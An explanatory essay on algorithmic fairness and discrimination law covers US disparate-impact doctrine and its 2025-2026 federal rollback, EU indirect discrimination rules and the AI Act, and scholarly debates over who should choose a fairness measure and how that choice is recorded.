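Under Title VII, workers who challenge a disparity in hiring usually have to identify the particular practice that caused it. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that it wasn't enough to show that most cannery workers were not white and most of the other staff were. If a company screens résumés with a model and then holds interviews, a rejected applicant has to show which stage produced the gap. If the parts of a process can't be separated, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.

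The second step concerns what the model predicts. If the model scores applicants on how closely they resemble current staff, the employer has to show that this resemblance is relevant to the job, which is a question of construct validity.

### What the four-fifths guideline measures

The best-known test for the first step comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, which is below 0.8.

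The ratio of women's to men's rates depends on whether it compares acceptances or rejections. If an employer accepts 80% of women and 96% of men, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.83, although the employer rejects women five times as often as men. If it accepts 3% of women and 4% of men, the ratio is 0.75, although the rates differ by only one percentage point.

Small numbers also make the ratio unstable. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the employer interviews 12 men and 9 women, the ratio is again 0.75. Interviewing one more woman would raise it to 0.83. The guidelines let agencies disregard a larger gap that is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and act on a smaller one that is both statistically and practically significant.

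Showing even a large and reliable gap completes only the first of the three steps. A shipyard that tests welders by having them weld may select one group at half the rate of another and still have a sound defence. An employer that sets different cutoffs for men and women so that women reach 80% of the men's rate meets the ratio but breaks another provision of Title VII, which since 1991 has banned different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Setting a separate threshold for each group, a standard technical repair, can therefore turn a possible case of disparate impact into a clear case of disparate treatment.

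New Haven, Connecticut, ran into this conflict when white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and discarded the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Court also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By analogy, a developer who compares equally accurate models before using one is in a safer legal position than a developer who changes the results afterwards.

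### The federal government changes course

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability and to review pending cases and existing court settlements. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so agencies have worked mainly on their own regulations.

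The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Until the repeal took effect on 10 December 2025, a police force with Justice Department funding could not use criteria that had a discriminatory effect, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The Department of Transportation (2026) repealed its own rules in June 2026. The Education Department did the same for schools in July, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

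In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test was the basis for holding a lender liable for a neutral policy with unequal results. The bureau published the rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

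For employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It kept the three steps but reinterpreted them. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. The applicant would have to prove that an alternative works just as well, and would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. That standard would be hard to meet with a predictive model, because a version that looks fairer on old records often loses its advantage on new ones, as Laufer and colleagues found.

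In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths ratio.

### The case for the change

In the order, Trump argues that equality means equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that the law should treat people as individuals rather than as members of a group. He says disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, so businesses balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. This overstates the doctrine, because an employer can defend a disparity by showing that its practice is job-related, and the cannery workers could not win in 1989 with statistics alone.

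The argument about incentives is stronger. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, and that the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for just one type of validation study. An employer may find it cheaper to adjust its hiring numbers than to defend its test. The office concludes that the government is then pressing employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do itself. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way, even though Congress had amended that law to cover discriminatory results.

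The opinion treats even a race-neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A firm that searches for an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap arguably has that purpose, yet under the third step it can be liable if it refuses to use such a model.

For Title VI and lending, the government relies more on the wording of the statutes. The Justice Department cites *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court described Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination and found the impact rules in "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the consumer bureau notes that the Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows impact claims.

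### The case against it

Opponents start from *Griggs*, where the Court spoke of "built-in headwinds" that hold people back whatever an employer intends. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights accuses the president of "fundamentally misunderstanding the law" in a section title of *Trump's Executive Order*. It objects that agencies must now also ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions won in earlier cases. The consumer law group NCLC makes a similar complaint about lending in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The bureau's past enforcement in lending included an initiative against redlining.

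Predictive models strengthen this side of the argument. A law that covers only intentional discrimination would probably miss a case like the health-care software that predicted cost instead of illness, because its developers had a plausible reason for that choice.

Checking for disparities may also become harder. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to report the make-up of their workforce each year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the agency voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the requirement. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that collecting the figures may encourage employers to stereotype and discriminate. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against, accused her colleagues of "kneecapping" the agency's ability to protect workers.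 They disagree about what people do when they see a disparity, and *Ricci* shows that Lucas's worry has some basis. But without the figures, the agency would lose one way of finding intentional discrimination, which both sides say they oppose.

### What is left

How much of the doctrine survives depends on where each law's impact rule came from.

| US law | Source of the impact rule | Position in late 2026 |
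|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | The statute itself, since 1991 | Individuals can still sue, but federal agencies give such cases low priority |
| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Agency regulations | Several agencies have repealed theirs, and individuals have been unable to sue under them since 2001 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (lending) | Regulation B | The bureau has removed the test, and courts may or may not accept its reading |
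| Fair Housing Act (housing) | A Supreme Court decision of 2015 | The decision stands, with limits the Court set |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (jobs) | A Supreme Court decision of 2005 | The Office of Legal Counsel left it aside |

The June opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. A rejected applicant could still sue an employer that relies on it and win. Former EEOC leaders have called it a risk to employers, as Husch Blackwell reports in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). For lending, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may disagree with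 the CFPB.

States and cities have their own laws. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that apply disparate impact to employment, housing and lending, among other areas, and cover automated decision tools. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish each group's selection rate as a ratio of the highest group's rate, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 only has to disclose it under the city's rule, though the same ratio may lead to a lawsuit under Title VII. Trump's order told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws, so these may also be challenged in court.

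### Compared with whom?

Courts have continued to restrict disparate impact doctrine since the summer. In September 2026 a federal judge permanently barred the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing certain Title VI impact requirements against Louisiana entities, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*.

In October the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case from Montgomery County, Maryland, in which the parties disagree about how to measure the disparity. Four selective middle schools there admit pupils by lottery, and children from more affluent schools need higher test scores to enter the lottery. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that a group of parents calls this a disguised way of admitting fewer Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed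 the case because Asian American children were still doing well compared with their share of applicants.

Suppose, for illustration, that Asian American children make up 30% of applicants and a new policy cuts their share of places from 50% to 40%. They are still overrepresented relative to the applicant pool, but they have a fifth fewer places than under the old policy. The justices will consider whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must prove disproportionate harm at all.

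The case concerns intentional discrimination, and disparities are useful evidence of it even to people who reject disparate-impact liability. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one sign of intent. In July 2025 the Attorney General recommended that federally funded organisations evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* finds this in tension with the rule's repeal five months later.

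### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Even a helpful rule isn't necessary if a less harmful one would have worked as well. Other directives apply similar definitions to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, though some of them cover only employment. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the institution has to prove that there was none.

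EU law has no four-fifths ratio. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said these figures alone didn't seem to show a considerable difference, but a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time.

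The choice of groups can also decide a case. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra proof of identity because of his birthplace. The Court held that a country of birth doesn't by itself reveal someone's ethnic origin, and found no discrimination under the directive. An audit like the benefits office's, which compares applicants born at home and abroad, might therefore prove little in an EU court without evidence of how particular ethnic groups had fared.

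The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 10 requires these companies to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article mentions the risk that a system's outputs become its future inputs, as happens when police patrol where they recorded crime before. It doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap.

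Testing for bias often requires data to which European privacy law gives special protection, such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act permits developers of high-risk systems to use such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age don't have this special protection, so the ordinary privacy rules apply to them.

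The Act as passed set most duties for high-risk systems to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data beyond high-risk systems.

Suppose exam-monitoring software accuses 16% of honest students from one ethnic group of cheating, and 6% from another. In an EU country, a student could use this gap to make the school prove the software is necessary. In the United States, the Education Department could have treated the same gap as possible discrimination until July 2026, but now it would need to find intent to discriminate. The legal difference comes from a disagreement about whether equality requires institutions to remove barriers they can't justify, or only to stop treating people differently because of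 their group.

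## Who should choose the measure, and how?

The law seldom specifies which measure of fairness an institution must use, so someone inside the institution has to choose, often whoever happens to be building the model. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a task force report, lists three equity concerns behind the word "fairness", one of which is who gets to decide how algorithms are designed and used.

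Researchers have proposed four ways to proceed, which differ mainly in what they would change: the decision rule, the measure, the circumstances around the decision, or the plan to use a model at all.

### State the goal and let the model predict

A hiring manager who prefers men may lie about it or may not be aware of it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that models are easier to examine than people, because someone had to specify the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training data. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the model again, or retrain it on the same records to see whether the firm deliberately made it worse.

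A model also quantifies trade-offs. Suppose a college wants good first-year grades and a racially diverse class. It can rank Black and white applicants separately by predicted grades, then calculate the average predicted grade for every possible mix. The college must still decide which mix is best, but it does so knowing how much of one goal it gives up for the other.

On this view, withholding information from the model is usually a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine managers who rate men sensibly and give every woman the lowest score. A model without data on sex will rely on the ratings for everyone and underestimate the women, while a model with that data will learn to ignore the women's ratings.

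Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, turn this into a theorem. A planner with a limited number of places wants to maximise

Σ ψ<sub>g</sub> θ(g, w) t(g, w) P(g, w),

summed over every group g and set of characteristics w. P is the share of the population with those characteristics, θ their average outcome, t their chance of getting a place, and ψ<sub>g</sub> the weight the planner gives to group g. The best rule fills places in order of ψ<sub>g</sub>θ. If group A has a weight of 1 and group B a weight of 1.25, someone in B with a 48% chance of success ranks level with someone in A with a 60% chance. Raising B's weight to 1.5 moves B's applicants up the list, but the 48% stays the same. A concern for equity therefore changes the decision rule and never the prediction.

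The theorem holds even when labels are biased, but only because the planner has beliefs about how recorded outcomes relate to true ones. An office that simply fits a model to its records does not account for that relationship, and extra information can then do harm, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), which also starts from economics, is less supportive of leaving training unchanged, and warns that a model trained only on expected outcomes can itself raise equity concerns.

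A bigger difficulty is that people disagree about the goal. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a consensus on the outcome, and they ask whether criminal sentencing should depend only on reoffending. Virginia's judges evidently thought it should not. The best reply is that writing the target down at least lets opponents challenge it, as Obermeyer and colleagues challenged the hospital software's target.

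Kleinberg and colleagues' whole case depends on laws that require firms to store the data and the model for inspection. They expect trouble in the public sector, where agencies buy models from vendors who want to keep the details secret, and then can't afford to update them. They also cite a simulation in which New York could, in principle, have jailed 42% fewer defendants with no increase in crime. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often ignored the score, which is a reason for caution about expecting the same result in practice.

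### Build better measures

Bian and You reject two opinions they have heard from colleagues and peer reviewers. One is that the field has enough fairness measures and should now build tools that use them. The other is that a measure only has to be mathematically correct, because social questions are other people's responsibility. A tool that optimises a crude measure may do harm, and many measures treat groups crudely, since their original definitions compare only two.

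Extending a measure to three groups involves a choice. Suppose an auditor treats one group as privileged, and a model flags 20% of that group, 10% of a second group and 30% of a third. Suppose also that the second and third groups are the same size.

| How the auditor extends demographic parity | Gap reported |
|---|---|
| Compare the privileged group with everyone else combined | 0 points |
| Average each other group's gap from the privileged group | 10 points |
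| Average the gaps between all pairs of groups | 13.3 points |

All three versions are mathematically sound. In Bian and You's experiments on public datasets, the version that combines groups often behaved differently from the others.

The first two also require somebody to say which group is privileged, and numbers alone can be misleading. Bian and You give the example of foreign workers in Denmark, who may earn more than Danes because their work permits depend on salary. Higher pay doesn't make them the privileged group. Recognizing this takes some knowledge of Danish immigration rules, which is why Bian and You want computer scientists to learn from the social sciences.

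Having more measures also gives people more opportunities to pick a flattering one, as Simson and colleagues showed. Reading a lot of sociology teaches a computer scientist about society but doesn't give them a mandate to decide what society owes people. Bian and You could fairly answer that institutions will use some number anyway, and that an auditor who reports a gap of zero in the example above has missed something important.

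Fish and Stark offer a partial safeguard by treating a measure as a hypothesis about what fairness requires in one setting. Experience might refute that hypothesis. If developers know the model leaves out something morally important, they should add it or deal with it another way.

### Change what surrounds the decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues against both sides of the COMPAS dispute by imagining a risk score that makes no mistakes. The score would satisfy both error-rate balance and calibration, but a court that followed it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants than white ones. Green holds that Black defendants do reoffend more often on average, and that bias in the records does not fully explain the difference, because discrimination has left Black communities in conditions that produce crime. A court that followed a perfect score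 would then punish people for those conditions while appearing fair.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. The relational response reduces the gap in risk, for example through schooling, welfare and affordable housing. The structural response reduces what happens to people who are scored as risky. A court might stop detaining people for minor charges, or offer help to those with high scores. Green considers these reforms before asking whether an algorithm has a use. Some do, such as those that several US states use to clear old criminal records.

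Chouldechova's equation shows the effect of each response. In the earlier example, the two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, flags are right 60% of the time, and the model misses 40% of positives. Suppose a flag means ten days in jail.

| | Innocent people flagged, A and B | Average days lost per innocent person, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 40% and 10% | 4 and 1 |
| Relational: A's base rate falls to 30% | 17% and 10% | 1.7 and 1 |
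| Structural: a flag costs one day | 40% and 10% | 0.4 and 0.1 |
| Both | 17% and 10% | 0.17 and 0.1 |

"Escaping" overstates what the reforms achieve. Base rates still differ in every row, so the measures still conflict, and when only the structural response is applied, an innocent person in group A still loses four times as many days as one in the other group. Green accepts that the theorem holds. The reforms make it matter less, which may help someone facing ten days in jail more than closing the gap between groups would.

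Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, reach a similar place from political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just world and treats each difference from it as a fault to correct. They think most fairness measures do this on a small scale, with parity as the perfect world, and they see three problems:

- Parity overlooks injustice that involves no comparison. A judge who refuses parole to everybody, whatever the facts, treats all groups equally and violates everyone's rights.
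- A gap doesn't reveal its own cause, so closing it directly can backfire. Someone who pictures a just society as race-blind may conclude that ending race-conscious policies will bring it about, and so block attempts to repair past wrongs.
- Ideal theory often assumes that everyone else does their duty. It therefore says little about what an employer should do when the schools haven't done theirs.

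The alternative is to start from an actual complaint, find its cause and ask who can fix it. Drawing on Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh adds that many institutions and habits can together hold a group back without anyone intending it. A measure of how one system distributes benefits and burdens won't capture that. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) applies the idea to education. Language software that treats African American speech as ungrammatical also helps to preserve a ranking of dialects that existed before the software.

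An official with 400 applications to process by Friday may reply that housing policy isn't their job. The same is true of most upstream reforms, which is the weak point of this position, but it is much less true of downstream ones. The benefits office can't end poverty among people born abroad, but it can decide this week to keep paying them while it checks their claims. People also disagree about whether institutions should try to undo old inequalities at all, so this position needs a political argument as much as the choice of a formula does.

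### Don't build it

Fish and Stark say that whether to build a system is perhaps the most critical decision a team makes. They think some technologies are so harmful in conception that careful design makes little difference. In other cases, the warning sign is a mismatch between the goal and the means, such as promising to treat people as equals through a system that profiles only the poor. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised this kind of objection when it asked the city to stop.

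It is hard to know what a system will do without building it, and building it may hurt people. Fish and Stark propose that teams write down their goals first, so that the system can fail a trial. Otherwise a designer can redefine fairness as whatever the finished system does.

If an institution refuses a model, something else will make the decision, and that may be biased too. Kleinberg and colleagues think hidden bias does most damage in unstructured human judgement, and Amsterdam's test of its caseworkers also found bias. This is a strong argument against refusal when the only alternative is the old process, but the institution often has another option, such as the benefits office's clearer form. Refusal makes most sense where such an option exists, or where nobody can check the target against anything better and people the model wrongly flags have no quick way to undo the harm.

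Other scholars had already argued that choosing a fairness measure is a political task that should be done democratically. Green objects that if citizens may choose only the measure, someone else has already decided that there will be a model. Green would give the public a say in that decision too.

### Which measure do people prefer?

One way to involve people in choosing a measure is to survey them. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed online workers pairs of hypothetical algorithms and asked which one was more discriminatory. Their software chose each new pair based on earlier answers, to find the formal definition of fairness that best matched each person's choices. Some participants judged algorithms that predicted crime, and others judged algorithms that predicted skin cancer. In both settings, the best match was usually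 demographic parity, the simplest definition. It remained the most common match when the researchers explained the alternatives.

That makes confusion a less likely explanation, but the question itself may have affected people's answers. The word "discriminatory" invites people to compare what each group gets. People asked which algorithm a hospital should use might care more about detecting cancer, and the same study found that people gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were high.

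In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) interviewed people closer to the decision, about a dozen parents and social workers, as they explored a model's predictions about families. Most preferred equal error rates to equal flagging rates. Because the two studies found different preferences, it isn't safe to conclude that people prefer demographic parity. The studies differ in topic, sample and method, so they can't show which of these produced the different answers.

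People's answers also depend on whether they gain from the decision. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, describe an experiment with five styles of explanation. The explanations helped people understand a decision, but their view of its fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable. Rasel and colleagues also point out that most research on perceived fairness comes from Western countries. In their own survey, they ask Bangladeshi university students about services the students use, including ride-sharing apps and beauty filters.

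In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) want systems to pass both a formal audit and the judgement of the people subject to the decisions. Formal measures mostly concern who gets what, while people also care about whether the process was impartial and whether anyone explained it respectfully. Their early-stage project offers hypotheses instead of results. One is that people judge a system by their own, often mistaken, idea of how it works. If so, they could reject a good system or accept a bad one, which is why Lindermayr and colleagues aim for informed judgements and not just approval.

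### Letting people build the rule

Surveys leave the design to somebody else, whereas WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, involved people in it. Lee's team worked with a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food and has volunteers drive it to organisations that need it. Someone has to decide where each donation goes, and the neediest recipient may be a long drive away.

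Roughly two dozen donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff took part. Each built a small model of their priorities, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing a scoring rule. When a donation came in, every model ranked the recipients, and the software combined the rankings as votes. Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs. According to the study, the resulting algorithm distributed food better, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been choosing recipients.

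This is good evidence that people without technical training can help to design an allocation rule. It is weaker evidence about courts or fraud investigations, because in this case everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and nobody risked losing their liberty or their rent money.

### When participants disagree

Voting can fail even when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose the benefits office asks three panels of equal size to rank three measures.

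| Panel | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Error-rate balance | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Investigators | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Error-rate balance |
| Councillors | Demographic parity | Error-rate balance | Predictive parity |

Two of the three panels prefer error-rate balance to predictive parity, two prefer predictive parity to demographic parity, and two prefer demographic parity to error-rate balance. Whichever measure the office adopts, two panels would prefer the same alternative.

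WeBuildAI used the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in a ranking. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, every measure here ties at three points. If the office counts the investigators' panel twice, predictive parity wins with five. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the result. In Pittsburgh, the participants themselves gave staff the largest share of the vote.

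Consultation can also have little influence on the decision. An office that asks for advice after signing a contract with a vendor may change a feature or two, but it is unlikely to drop the model. An office can also steer the advice it gets by choosing whom to consult.

A majority can also be wrong. Under some measures of fair procedure, a model's score is the share of people who think it fair to use every one of its features. Suppose the office surveys 100 residents, 90 of them born in the country, and 88 accept the use of birthplace as a sign of fraud. If nobody objects to the other features, the model scores 88%. Bian and You warn that such measures can bring in human prejudice, as this one would, even though the survey looks democratic.

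The parole example from Fazelpour and Lipton suggests a limit on what should be decided by vote. A prisoner's right to have a judge consider the facts of the case doesn't depend on how other prisoners fare, or on how many people would give it up on the prisoner's behalf. A vote is a reasonable way to decide whether the office should tolerate a gap of two or four points, but a poor way to decide whether someone may lose a payment without a hearing.

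### What to write down

Under all four positions, someone still has to choose a measure, and each position works better if the institution records that choice before anyone sees results. Here is how the benefits office might do that.

| Part of the record | What it should state | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What the office owes people, and what it will give up for it | Honest applicants should not lose payments because of where they were born, even if the office misses some overpayments |
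| Construct | The abstract quality at stake | Hardship from a mistaken suspicion |
| Groups | Which groups, who classified people, which combinations | Birthplace, sex and parenthood, as applicants report them, separately and together |
| Measure | The rate, its denominator and the limits | Share of honest applicants whose payment stopped: at most 5% in any group, with no gap above 2 points |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the measure to work, and how to check | Investigators search equally hard in every group. Staff open random files every year to test this |
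| Contest | Who can challenge what, and what happens then | Any applicant can appeal a stopped payment. A panel of claimants can suspend the model until the office answers in public |

The entries depend on each other. The measure counts stopped payments instead of flags because the construct is hardship. The 5% limit prevents the office from closing the gap by stopping more honest people's payments. The office also uses the random files to estimate how many honest applicants each group contains, which it needs to calculate the rate.

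The office should also record which options it rejected and why, including the option of using no model. An outsider can then see that the office considered the clearer form, and can object if the office rejected it only because it already had the software.

The last row needs two routes because an appeal only lets an applicant correct a mistake about her own claim. She can't use it to argue that the office chose the wrong groups or set the limit too high, so somebody outside the office also needs the power to reopen the other five rows.
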